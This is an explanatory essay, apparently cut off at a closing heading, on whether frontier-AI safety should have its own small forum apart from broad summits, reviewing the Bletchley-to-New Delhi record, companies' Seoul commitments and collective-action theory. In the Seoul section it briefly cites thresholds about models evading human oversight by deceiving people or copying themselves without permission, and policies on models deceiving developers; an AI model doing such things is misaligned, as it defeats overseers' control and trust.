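# Whether advanced-AI safety needs a separate forum from broad multi-stakeholder AI governance

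## What the proposal says and what it would divide

International AI governance is the effort by governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups to agree across borders on how to build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, much of that effort has gone into summits at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), with another due in Geneva in June 2027. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, also met the heads of technology companies in June 2026. A few weeks later the UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it describes as a platform for all governments and relevant stakeholders (United Nations, 2026). In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) contrasted the G7 meeting with a new UN scientific panel that all 193 member states set up, and saw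 a choice about who sets the terms.

The decision is whether to give the safety of the most capable AI systems its own forum, with a small membership, while a larger and more open body deals with AI in general. A government can support this in several ways, and it can want separate discussions without wanting separate institutions.

### The terms

*Advanced AI* means AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most powerful systems available at the time. The definition comes almost verbatim from *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published shortly before the Paris summit. The memo is the fullest statement of the proposal to divide the work.

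The memo gives two versions of the definition. The summary covers the most powerful systems "today", while a later footnote covers the most powerful "available" systems, across current and future generations. Read literally, the summary fixes the threshold at the level of January 2025, which more developers would meet each year as the technology spreads. The footnote's threshold rises as the field advances, which keeps the group small. That fits the proposal better, since Velasco and colleagues count on having only a handful of companies to invite.

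*Public-interest AI* is AI that people develop and deploy mainly to serve collective well-being, for instance in health, education or science. It can also be advanced, since "advanced" refers to capability rather than purpose. For example, a hospital might use one of the most capable models to help its doctors.

*Multilateral* talks take place between governments, usually many of them. *Multi-stakeholder* talks also admit companies, researchers and civil society. A meeting of five governments and five AI companies is therefore multi-stakeholder but very small, while the UN General Assembly is multilateral and very large. A "broad" forum can mean one with more countries or one with more kinds of participant, and a proposal may be broad in only one of these senses.

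### Four arrangements that people confuse

One possibility is a single broad forum that includes everybody and covers every AI subject. The UN's Global Dialogue comes close to this. Another is one summit series with a single host and calendar but two tracks, in which a small group works on advanced AI and a large one discusses other matters. A third is two separate forums, each with its own members, mandate and staff, connected only as far as their members agree. A fourth is a core forum alone, whose founders leave the wider questions to the bodies that already handle them.

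Velasco and colleagues propose the series with two tracks, so their proposal gives only limited support to arguments for greater separation. Their main reasons are that advanced AI needs concentrated attention, that no other forum specialises in it, and that a smaller group reaches concrete agreements more easily. If those reasons are good, they justify a separate agenda and guest list, but not yet a separate institution.

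Anyone who wants two forums has to show that sharing a summit does some harm. The wide track might take up leaders' time even with its own room and agenda, or a country whose participation is essential might join a small standalone body but refuse a seat in a track. Anyone arguing for a core forum alone must also explain what would make it acceptable to outsiders, since Velasco and colleagues rely on the wide track for that. They do leave a little room for this option. In their conclusion they ask the series to keep its focus on advanced AI "either as a unique theme or through a core track", and a summit about nothing else would satisfy the first alternative.

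### What the summits should be about

The memo begins with scope, the range of issues a body takes up. Its model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out ozone-depleting substances, and it attributes the agreement's success partly to a clearly defined subject. It argues that a clear scope helps a body avoid duplicating others and makes progress easier. It then compares three options for the summit series.

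Under the narrowest option, the summits would deal only with the governance of advanced AI, and chiefly with its safety, as at Bletchley. Participants could concentrate on serious risks, but governments that care about what AI can do for them may see the summits as devoted to its dangers and stay away.

The middle option keeps the focus on the most capable systems but adds the opportunities they offer. Participants might discuss how advanced AI could speed up scientific discovery, or how to give more countries fair access to it. Velasco and colleagues see a precedent for this option in Seoul.

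The widest option includes AI issues with no special connection to advanced systems, such as general cybersecurity or misinformation. The organisers of the Paris summit took this approach, with workstreams on subjects such as the future of work. The authors concede that this brings in more people, but they worry that the summits would then involve many more technology companies and get caught up in existing disputes, such as those over regulating social media.

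The proposal would combine both agendas in two tracks. Track 1, the core track, would discuss the governance and safety of advanced AI, including cross-border risks, the convergence of national regulations and "geostrategic" topics. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public interest and what it means for society more widely.

The memo's Track 2 is an official part of a summit, to which a host government invites other governments. In diplomacy, "track 2" normally means informal talks between people outside government, such as academics and retired officials. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), uses the phrase in that sense, so "Track 2" can have either meaning in writing about AI diplomacy.

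A less obvious difficulty is that the memo divides the tracks in two different ways. Most of its descriptions divide them by type of question, with the risks of advanced AI in Track 1 and its opportunities in Track 2. Elsewhere, Track 2 covers AI in general and builds on the French precedent, which is closer to a division by type of system, between advanced AI and all other AI.

The choice matters for a country that builds no advanced AI but fears that somebody will use it to attack the country's power grid. If the tracks divide risk from opportunity, its concern belongs to Track 1, where it has no seat, and it is invited only to discuss benefits. If they divide advanced AI from ordinary AI, that concern still belongs to Track 1, but the country can at least raise the risks of ordinary AI in Track 2. The phrase about "broader implications for society" might let it raise either. Velasco and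 colleagues do not settle how the tracks divide, so an organiser who adopted their plan would have to decide.

### Who would take part

According to the proposal, a summit with the UN's universal membership would be taken seriously everywhere, but the size and variety of the group could make agreement harder and the summit less focused. A small group could agree on more but would look like an exclusive club. The proposal compares four ways of choosing participants.

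The first is to let the host decide who attends, as the series has done so far. This is quick, and the host can fit the guest list to the agenda. But attendance then changes with the host, and those left out may suspect favouritism. A mild corrective suggested in the proposal is to have the previous and next hosts help draw up the list.

A curated membership would consist of a fixed set of countries that meet published criteria. Members would know one another and might commit to more, and outsiders would know how to qualify. But fair criteria are hard to agree on, and a few powerful countries could dominate.

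A blended model has a permanent core of members, plus guests whom each host picks. It allows some continuity and some variety but risks friction between members and guests.

Universal participation opens the summit to every country, perhaps with a mechanism for regional balance. It does best on legitimacy, which the authors define as broad recognition that the summit is a fair and representative place to make decisions about advanced AI. They expect it to do worst on results, because so many participants with such different interests would have to agree on any text.

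The two-track recommendation combines the curated and blended models. Track 1 would have membership criteria, reviewed periodically, which could include a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts and the state of its regulation. The leading AI companies would also take part in Track 1, at least as observers. Track 2 would include a wider set of countries, but only by invitation, whereas the UN Dialogue is open to all.

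The Bletchley summit already had a somewhat similar structure. By the memo's account, ministers from all 28 invited participants met on the first day, and a smaller set of leaders met on the second and agreed an additional statement on safety testing. But both days were about advanced AI, whereas the memo would have the larger group discuss a different subject. In that respect, its design departs further from the early summits than the memo suggests.

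### Who would control what

The plan's provisions on control are spread across its chapters on hosting, participants and agendas. Together, they give Track 1 members control over much more than their own track.

| Matter | Who would decide |
|---|---|
| Who hosts | Track 1 countries vote, and only they may bid |
| Track 1's agenda | A steering committee of Track 1 members |
| Track 2's agenda | The host, itself a Track 1 country |
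| Track 2's countries | The host invites them; the steering committee may also propose them |
| A summit's final deliverables | The host |

Political declarations would also come mainly from Track 1. Velasco and colleagues advise governments to concentrate their political effort there, though they acknowledge that Track 2 could produce other useful things.

Each of these rules is sensible enough on its own. They are meant to ensure that hosts have experience and money, and that successive summits build on each other. Together, though, they mean that a Track 1 country will always set Track 2's agenda, because the host sets it and only a Track 1 country can host. A government outside Track 1 could attend every summit for a decade and never choose a topic, unless Track 1's members first admitted it.

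The memo proposes that hosting rotate between regions, with the Track 1 countries in each region bidding for their turn. It qualifies this with "when feasible", and rotation would not always be feasible, because its illustrative list of members has no country from Africa or Latin America. The list also omits Switzerland, which is the next host, as Schneider (2026) confirmed on the country's behalf in *From New Delhi to Geneva*. The United Arab Emirates, which is on the list, will co-chair in 2027 and host in 2028, according to SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition* (2026). Applied strictly, the memo's hosting rule would have excluded Geneva unless the members had first added Switzerland, which fits poorly with the memo's advice to favour neutral venues.

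The rest of the proposal is meant to provide continuity between summits. Three successive hosts would plan together, an arrangement diplomats call a troika, within a multi-year roadmap. A small permanent staff would carry over from summit to summit, and each host would add its own team. Summits would be annual, and the core group would hold an interim meeting to review technical progress and prepare the next summit. The authors list the "potential for a two-tiered system" as a drawback of these interim meetings, a fair concern, since the core countries would meet twice as often as the rest.

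Velasco and colleagues describe the summit series as a place for dialogue and consensus-building, with none of the UN's authority to make decisions, so Track 1 could not bind anybody. Its members' advantage would be deciding what the summits discuss and who is present when a text is drafted, which is how countries exert most of their influence in voluntary diplomacy.

### The objection that the authors concede

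Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on advanced AI may create artificial divisions within the wider field of AI governance. They argue that a dedicated track "remains justified" because advanced AI poses unique challenges and could have very large effects, and because countries are regulating it at different levels and need some coherence.

The one-sentence reply addresses only part of the objection. It gives a reason to think advanced AI is important, but the objection is that the boundary may be in the wrong place, and a subject can be important without being separable. The hospital's model is again a fair test. A security flaw in the model falls under Track 1 and the hospital's use of it falls under Track 2, but the same officials may well handle the consequences of both.

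Velasco had already given a better answer before the Paris summit in *The AI Summit Series*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). She pointed out that lawmakers already treat advanced AI as a distinct regulatory category, citing the EU's AI Act and a US executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which weakens her case, but the EU's law remains. If regulators can draw a workable line in law, diplomats can probably draw one for an agenda. The line will be rough, and the two tracks will need some way to pass business between them. The memo contains little on this, but it does propose ways to connect with the UN, such as sharing information and aligning meeting schedules, that could also link the two tracks.

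The memo lists thirty authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, two employees of Google DeepMind and five people at Chinese organisations. According to a note at the front, authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation because there are so many authors. Henry de Zoete, a main co-author who led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, told readers of the newsletter of AIGI, the Oxford initiative behind the memo, that "we can't wait 12 months" and that the world needed summits every six months. The memo recommends annual ones. The list of authors therefore does not show that all thirty support two tracks, or any particular division of powers between them.

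### One room for everyone who works on advanced AI

The GovAI post starts from the same complaint but proposes a different design. In it, Velasco argues that the summit series was losing its identity as its subject widened. Ministers and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several other gatherings to attend, and they will skip one that offers nothing distinctive. Those who do come cannot engage deeply with several workstreams at once. Hosts with fewer resources would also struggle to build on a predecessor's work if every summit had a different and longer list of topics.

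She proposes a single forum, mainly about advanced AI, whose agenda would follow the work of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. It would have no second track and no core group that deliberates apart from civil society. She suggests that the different categories of participant have equal representation on joint planning committees and working groups, though governments would still make the final decisions.

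The memo gives the leading companies a place in Track 1 but does not assure one for civil society. It says civil society brings essential perspectives and points to the open working groups of the Paris process as one way to include it. That is a smaller role than an equal share of a planning committee. Velasco earlier wanted close alignment with the safety institutes, but in the memo she and her colleagues warn that relying heavily on the institutes' network could make China feel excluded, because China was not a member.

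The two texts also differ in their definitions. The post covers only general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of task, while the memo also covers specialised ones. A highly capable model that could only design proteins would meet the memo's definition but not the post's.

Critics of the summits' structure go further than the GovAI post in the same direction. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*, an article in Tech Policy Press, describes a persistent gap between the government track and the places where academics and civil-society groups speak, and calls for "mingled tracks" in which they deliberate together. Like the memo, it criticises the series' lack of a secretariat and a governing framework, but it favours mixing the tracks over separating the government track more firmly. The two approaches are partly compatible, since organisers could mix the kinds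 of participant within a small track on advanced AI, which is roughly what the GovAI post describes.

### The update of July 2026

*The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) updated the memo eighteen months after it appeared. Fourteen people signed the update, including ten who had signed the original, but none of the original's five authors from Chinese organisations did.

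The update renews the main proposals for two tracks, coordinated agendas and technical meetings alongside the summits, and it calls for a more durable secretariat. The authors' diagnosis has changed, however. In early 2025 they thought that the flexible, improvised model had worked well so far and that some added structure could help preserve its success. By 2026 they hold that informal governance, agendas driven by hosts and an ad hoc secretariat are limiting the series' long-term effect on policy. They argue that the next phase should focus on institutional maturity.

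The UN Dialogue, which was only a plan when the memo was written, now exists, so governments have a broad forum whether or not the summits supply one. The summits have also grown, and advanced AI, which the authors wanted at the centre, has become less prominent in them. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, published by the think tank IAPS after the New Delhi summit, noted that the summit's declaration did not mention frontier AI, another name for advanced AI.

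The two-track model was mainly a way to balance focus against inclusion in the memo, but in the update it is meant to keep growing public engagement from displacing sustained work on frontier AI. That is closer to the argument an advocate of two separate forums would need, because it treats the growth of the wide agenda as a threat to the narrow one. Velasco and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a protected track within the series is the right safeguard. They may be right, but no summit has yet run on their model. The record of the summits that governments have held can be checked for signs that a wide agenda displaces a narrow one.

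## What the summits achieved as they widened

Governments and companies promised less about advanced AI as the summits took in more countries and subjects. This would be expected if a wide agenda displaces a narrow one, but it is much harder to tell whether the widening caused them to promise less.

### Four summits side by side

Press reports disagree about how many countries signed each text, partly because some joined late and partly because headline writers count organisations as nations. Official lists resolve most of the disagreement. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the declaration, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined a year later. Governments agreed two main texts at Seoul. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed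 a ministers' statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The Prime Minister of Canada's (2025) list for Paris has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives a later total of 61 countries and the same two organisations.

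India announced 88 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said they came from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three more countries soon joined, bringing the total to 89 countries and two organisations. The 91 "nations" in the headline of the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) include the two organisations.

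Attendance figures are less exact. The Seoul figure below comes from the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2024) and covers only the ministers' session. The Paris figure comes from the summit's own statement. The New Delhi figure comes from The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), which gives 81 endorsements in its headline but 88 in its text.

| Summit | Countries attending | Stated scope | Who signed or agreed | What they agreed on advanced AI |
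|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Safety of the most capable AI | Declaration: 28 countries and the EU. Testing statement: ten countries, the EU and leading companies | A shared account of the risks, a scientific report, and plans for governments to help test models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 30, plus the EU and UN | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders: ten countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU. Company commitments: 16 firms | A plan to propose thresholds for severe risk before Paris, and company safety frameworks by the same date |
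| Paris, February 2025 | Over 100 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or UK | No new commitment; signatories noted the earlier voluntary ones |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 118 | Seven pillars, one of them secure and trusted AI | 86 countries and two organisations at adoption, including the US, UK and China | Nothing specific to advanced AI in the declaration |

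The summits came to cover more subjects and include more countries, but the two didn't always grow together. At Seoul, the list of subjects grew while the number of countries barely changed. Both grew in Paris and again in New Delhi. Anyone arguing about "breadth" therefore has to specify whether they mean subjects or countries.

### Bletchley's two agreements

The Bletchley declaration covers a wide range of issues, although people remember the summit as the narrow one. Governments began with the opportunities AI offers in health, education and clean energy, then addressed fairness, privacy, bias and the needs of developing countries. They then singled out the most capable systems, which they thought could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

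The commitments that followed were mild. The signatories agreed on an agenda under which they would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop policies suited to those risks, including more transparency from developers and better tools for testing. They added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. No government promised to run a particular test, pass a law or limit what companies could build.

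A smaller group went further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists leaders from ten countries and the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. China had agreed to the declaration the day before but is not on this list. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate advanced models, both before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results with countries where a model would be deployed. In its press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies to judge the safety of their own models.

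This session is the closest the series has come to a core forum, and its members agreed on more than the full group had. Besides being few, they were easier to bring together because they included no strategic rival of the United States. The statement itself refers to cooperation between governments "with aligned interests". A group of eleven that included China might have agreed on less.

The agreement also did not hold up especially well. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to government testing before release. Six months later, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The summits had hardly widened by then, so their widening cannot explain the delay.

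Some of Bletchley's more durable results came from outside the small session. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), all the countries represented agreed to support a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, for which the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio. The British and American governments also each announced an AI safety institute around the summit, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted among the summit's major tangible outcomes in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. Neither government needed anyone else's agreement to create its institute, though the summit gave both an occasion to announce them.

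### Seoul's wider agenda and firmer promises

The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises on advanced AI of any summit in the series so far, which counts against the claim that breadth crowds out safety. Its leaders put innovation and inclusivity beside safety and called the three "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government. Seoul produced these promises despite being lower-profile than Bletchley. Companies sent legal representatives instead of chief executives, and civil society had little presence, according to IFOW's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*.

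In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the ministers addressed thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them. They said a model could cross such a threshold by giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or by being able to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The commitment was cautious, but it had a specific subject and a date, which most summit language lacks.

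The ten countries and the EU also issued a separate text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. They pledged to build links between their safety institutes.

Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but China is on neither list of signatories. Brazil and Ireland, which agreed to the Bletchley text, are also missing from the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand are new signatories.

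The companies made the strongest promise. Sixteen of them accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish, by the Paris summit, a *safety framework*, a document explaining how it handles severe risks. Nine of the companies were American, and the others included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

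Under the eight commitments, a company assesses the risks of its model, including before release, and sets thresholds beyond which it would consider those risks intolerable. It explains how it will keep the risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining commitments cover investment in these methods, internal responsibility, publication, and outsiders' role in checking the work.

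No government at any of the four summits accepted anything as strict as that fourth step. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and may revise its approach later if it gives public reasons. A company could comply with the text by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it.

The British and South Korean governments obtained these promises from companies and announced them on the summit's opening day, without needing twenty-seven ministers to negotiate the wording. So two determined hosts could in principle do the same alongside a conference of a hundred countries, if the companies still agreed.

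### How far the companies kept their word

Only six of the 16 companies had fully met the commitments when the Paris deadline passed. Four had partly met them and six had not, according to Seoul Commitment Tracker figures reported by ITU. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, produced the tracker by comparing what each company had published with every component of the commitments. It graded the policies mainly as written, and the grades involve a good deal of judgement. Meta, for example, had a framework but still counted among the companies that fell short. The Midas Project credited many of the policies with addressing the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and even the possibility that a model might deceive its developers.

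METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applies a simpler test, which is whether a company has published a framework at all. By March 2025, four more companies had joined, making 20 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that month listed seven that had published nothing suitable and two others, IBM and Samsung, whose documents covered the subject only in part. By December 2025, METR had removed only the chipmaker Nvidia from the list of seven, leaving 12 published frameworks from the 20 signatories. Nearly all the companies that published did so around the deadline, and the rest felt little pressure once it had passed.

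*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reaches the same total by counting eight companies in breach, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Western firms were also in breach. Mistral sat with the leaders at Bletchley and signed at Seoul, but had no framework at the end of 2025. It came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that also received a failing grade, never signed.

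Publishing a safety framework is weak evidence of its quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, in which companies never promised to match the nuclear industry. A more useful comparison is 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to explain changes publicly.

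AI companies have also made voluntary commitments outside any international forum, including eight that a group of them made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored the companies' public conduct against those commitments and found an average of 52%. The average was 17% for protecting model weights, the trained parameters needed to copy a model. The two studies use different scales, so the 52% and the 18% aren't directly comparable. But they do suggest that patchy follow-through is normal for voluntary promises by AI companies, whether they make them to one government or at an international summit.

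Legislators have since given the frameworks more force than the summits could. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must supply a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with giving the EU's code something to build on. The Seoul commitments therefore had an effect even though many signatories broke them, because they produced working examples of a document that lawmakers could then require.

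### Paris, where the thresholds were due

One of the French summit's five workstreams covered trust, safety and security. The others covered AI as a public good, the labour market, culture and global governance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concludes from this list that France emphasised access to AI and sharing its benefits. The same paper identifies work on thresholds, and on what to do when a model reaches them, as a key next step for the summit series after Seoul.

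The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention thresholds, testing before release or the companies' frameworks, although the frameworks were due that week.

This is the best evidence for the crowding-out claim, because ministers had scheduled a specific piece of work for a specific summit and the agreed text then omitted it. Participants instead turned to useful projects that did not concern the safety of advanced AI. They launched a platform for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

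Some safety work continued on schedule. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the successor to the study commissioned at Bletchley, appeared in January 2025, in time to inform the discussions in Paris. Over 90 experts contributed. A standing group of scientists could continue its work as the summits moved between hosts. No comparable group supported the work on thresholds, which relied only on a shared ambition among 27 governments.

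The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the American government gave no immediate reason. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its "national interest", according to Reuters. The British government also complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

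That second complaint gives some support to the crowding-out argument because it suggests that a government serious about security can find a broad declaration too weak to be worth signing. But it was a public justification, and governments can have other reasons for refusing that they do not announce. Paris gained China's signature but lost that of the United States, the other leading AI power and home to more than half the companies that had made commitments at Seoul.

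### New Delhi and the return of the great powers

The widest summit, in New Delhi, regained the support of the governments that had withheld it in Paris. The United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as The Week reported in *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). It was the first main declaration since Bletchley that the American, British and Chinese governments all supported. This is evidence against the view that a large membership makes agreement between rivals impossible.

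What they agreed to may explain this. The declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called "chakras": wider access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, AI for science, social empowerment, skills development, and efficient and resilient systems. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) notes that the declaration's principles are voluntary, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) says that it stresses respect for national sovereignty. It also omits frontier AI, as IAPS noted. Governments gave up almost nothing by endorsing it. The Bletchley Declaration had also required very little of its signatories, so the two differ more in subject than in how tightly they bind governments.

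The companies at New Delhi made two voluntary commitments. They would share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments could see the effects on jobs and skills. They would also improve the testing of their models in more languages and cultural settings.

These commitments are modest compared with those made at Seoul. They include no threshold, and no circumstance in which a company would hold a model back. The second one does matter for safety, since a safeguard tested only in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili. Ministers at Seoul had already called for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. A summit with many more non-English-speaking countries had good reason to pursue that point, and a small group of governments from the countries where developers are based might have neglected it.

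### Whether breadth was the cause

The first two summits, with about 30 countries each, produced new promises on the severe risks of advanced AI, while the later two, with a hundred or more each, produced none. But this pattern consists of only four events, and several other things also changed between the second and third summits.

The most obvious alternative explanation is politics. President Trump took office three weeks before Paris. Britain had also changed governments between Seoul and Paris, so neither of the two governments that founded safety institutes around Bletchley was still in power. With only these cases, nobody can separate the effect of a wider summit from that of a new American administration. But the Trump administration refused the Paris text and then endorsed one from a still wider summit a year later, which is evidence against a simple version of the breadth theory.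 Something about the content or the diplomacy must have mattered more to the administration than the number of countries.

Hosts also have different priorities, and they choose both the guests and the subjects. Britain called its meeting a safety summit because its government cared about safety. France wanted a summit about public benefit and India wanted one about development, and each invited the countries needed for that purpose. On this account, the host's priorities explain both the wide guest list and the thin safety text, and cutting the guest list would not have made the French or Indian governments any keener on thresholds. Velasco and colleagues give this some support in their own memo. They write that the early summits benefited from hosts with expertise in advanced AI safety, which later hosts might not share to the same degree, and that success depended heavily on the host's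 ability to organise quickly and secure commitments.

The work also became harder with each summit. At Bletchley, governments had to recognise a problem, and at Seoul they had to promise to define its limits. In Paris they would have had to say what those limits were, which meant accepting in principle that a company in their own country might have to withhold a product. The first agreements in a series are usually the easiest, so a third summit might well have stalled at the same point even with only 28 countries.

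The companies' own frameworks suggest that the number of participants at the Paris summit doesn't fully explain why governments failed to agree on a measurable risk limit. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that they often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. These companies didn't need foreign ministries to agree to their policies, but they still often could not or would not set measurable limits.

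These rival explanations do not rule out the breadth theory. Leaders' time is limited, and a summit with five workstreams has less of it for each. Seoul added a few subjects and still made progress on safety, but its agenda was far narrower than that of Paris and its membership was almost the same as Bletchley's, so it does not show that a summit of a hundred countries would do equally well. Breadth may also have combined with the other causes by giving an unenthusiastic host plenty of other achievements to announce.

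The record is fairly good evidence that nothing in the present arrangement stops a host from dropping unfinished safety work. Ministers assigned the thresholds to the next summit, the next host had other priorities, and no committee or secretariat was responsible for bringing the thresholds back. A reserved place on the agenda, as the two-track model proposes, would address that failure, and a permanent staff with a list of overdue items might too. A separate forum would also address it, but the four summits include no example of one, so they give no reason to prefer it.

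There would be stronger evidence against the breadth theory if a host that cares about advanced AI brought a hundred countries together and still obtained firm commitments on its safety. Geneva in 2027 could provide such a test. If a small meeting held under the current American administration failed to agree on thresholds, as the Paris summit did, the size of that summit would look much less important.

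## Which safety problems a small group can settle

Velasco and colleagues expect a small group to reach concrete agreements more easily than a large one. Economists and political scientists have debated that claim since the 1960s, mostly in relation to trade unions, fishing fleets and greenhouse gases. Their work supports the claim for some problems but not others, so the case for a core forum depends on what its founders want it to do.

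### Why fewer parties may agree on more

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic argument that small groups are better than large ones at supplying collective goods, which everybody in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to provide them. In a large group, each member gets only a small share of the benefit its own effort produces, and hardly anyone notices if it does nothing. In a small group, shirking is easy to see, and one member may gain enough from the good to provide it alone. Larger groups are also harder to organise. Olson still expected most small groups to supply too little of the good, though they would fall less short than large ones.

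*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) studies yes-or-no choices, such as whether to wear a helmet or join a treaty. In the cases relevant here, each person does better by refusing, whatever the others do, yet everyone does better if enough people accept than if nobody does. Schelling looked for the smallest group whose members gain by accepting even if everyone else refuses. If that group is the whole population, only a universal agreement is worth signing. If it is smaller, its members can go ahead without the rest, though they may resent the free riders, who gain even more.

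Suppose several countries each decide whether to hold back some risky kind of AI development. A country that holds back loses *c*, perhaps in revenue, but makes every country safer, including itself. Each country values that extra safety at *b*. If *k* countries hold back, each of them receives *kb* and loses *c*, so they gain when *kb* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a country that holds back gives up *c* = 10 and provides a benefit of *b* = 3 to every country, including itself. A country that holds back alone loses 7 overall. If three hold back, each receives 9 and still loses 1. If four hold back, each receives 12 and ends up 2 ahead, so four is the smallest group that gains. If there are sixteen countries in all, the other twelve also receive 12 each and give up nothing.

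If one of the four left, the other three would lose by the agreement and would probably drop it, leaving the deserter with zero. Leaving would be the better choice only if the other three carried on, because the deserter would then receive 9 for nothing. A fifth member, by contrast, would be 5 ahead if it stayed and 12 ahead if it left, since the remaining four would still have reason to continue. Without outside enforcement, an agreement like this therefore tends to stay near the smallest size that works. Small groups have a real advantage here, because every member knows that its own departure would end the deal.

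Such a group also achieves much less than a universal agreement would. The net gains of all sixteen countries total 152 when four hold back and 608 when all sixteen do. Better enforcement might not close the gap. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) assumes complete information and binding contracts, which removes the usual explanations for free riding, but still identifies the way coalitions form as a potential source of waste. A country that expects others to form a group without it has a reason to stay out.

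The model assumes that all countries are alike, that everyone can see who has complied, and that outsiders do not change their behaviour in response. An error in the last assumption matters most, as two of Schelling's examples show. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to spread the cost, because a free rider's ship does not dim the light. But whalers who agree to a quota will be no better off, however many of them take part, if enough outsiders hunt without limit.

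Schelling also describes a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. With 100 owners, 90 can keep it clear by each sailing a third of the time, since their 30 ships and the 10 outsiders' make 40. With 120 owners, all have to join. A shared method for testing AI models is more like the lighthouse, while an agreement to slow AI development is more like the quota or the harbour, and each capable developer outside it makes it harder to keep.

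### Counting the parties

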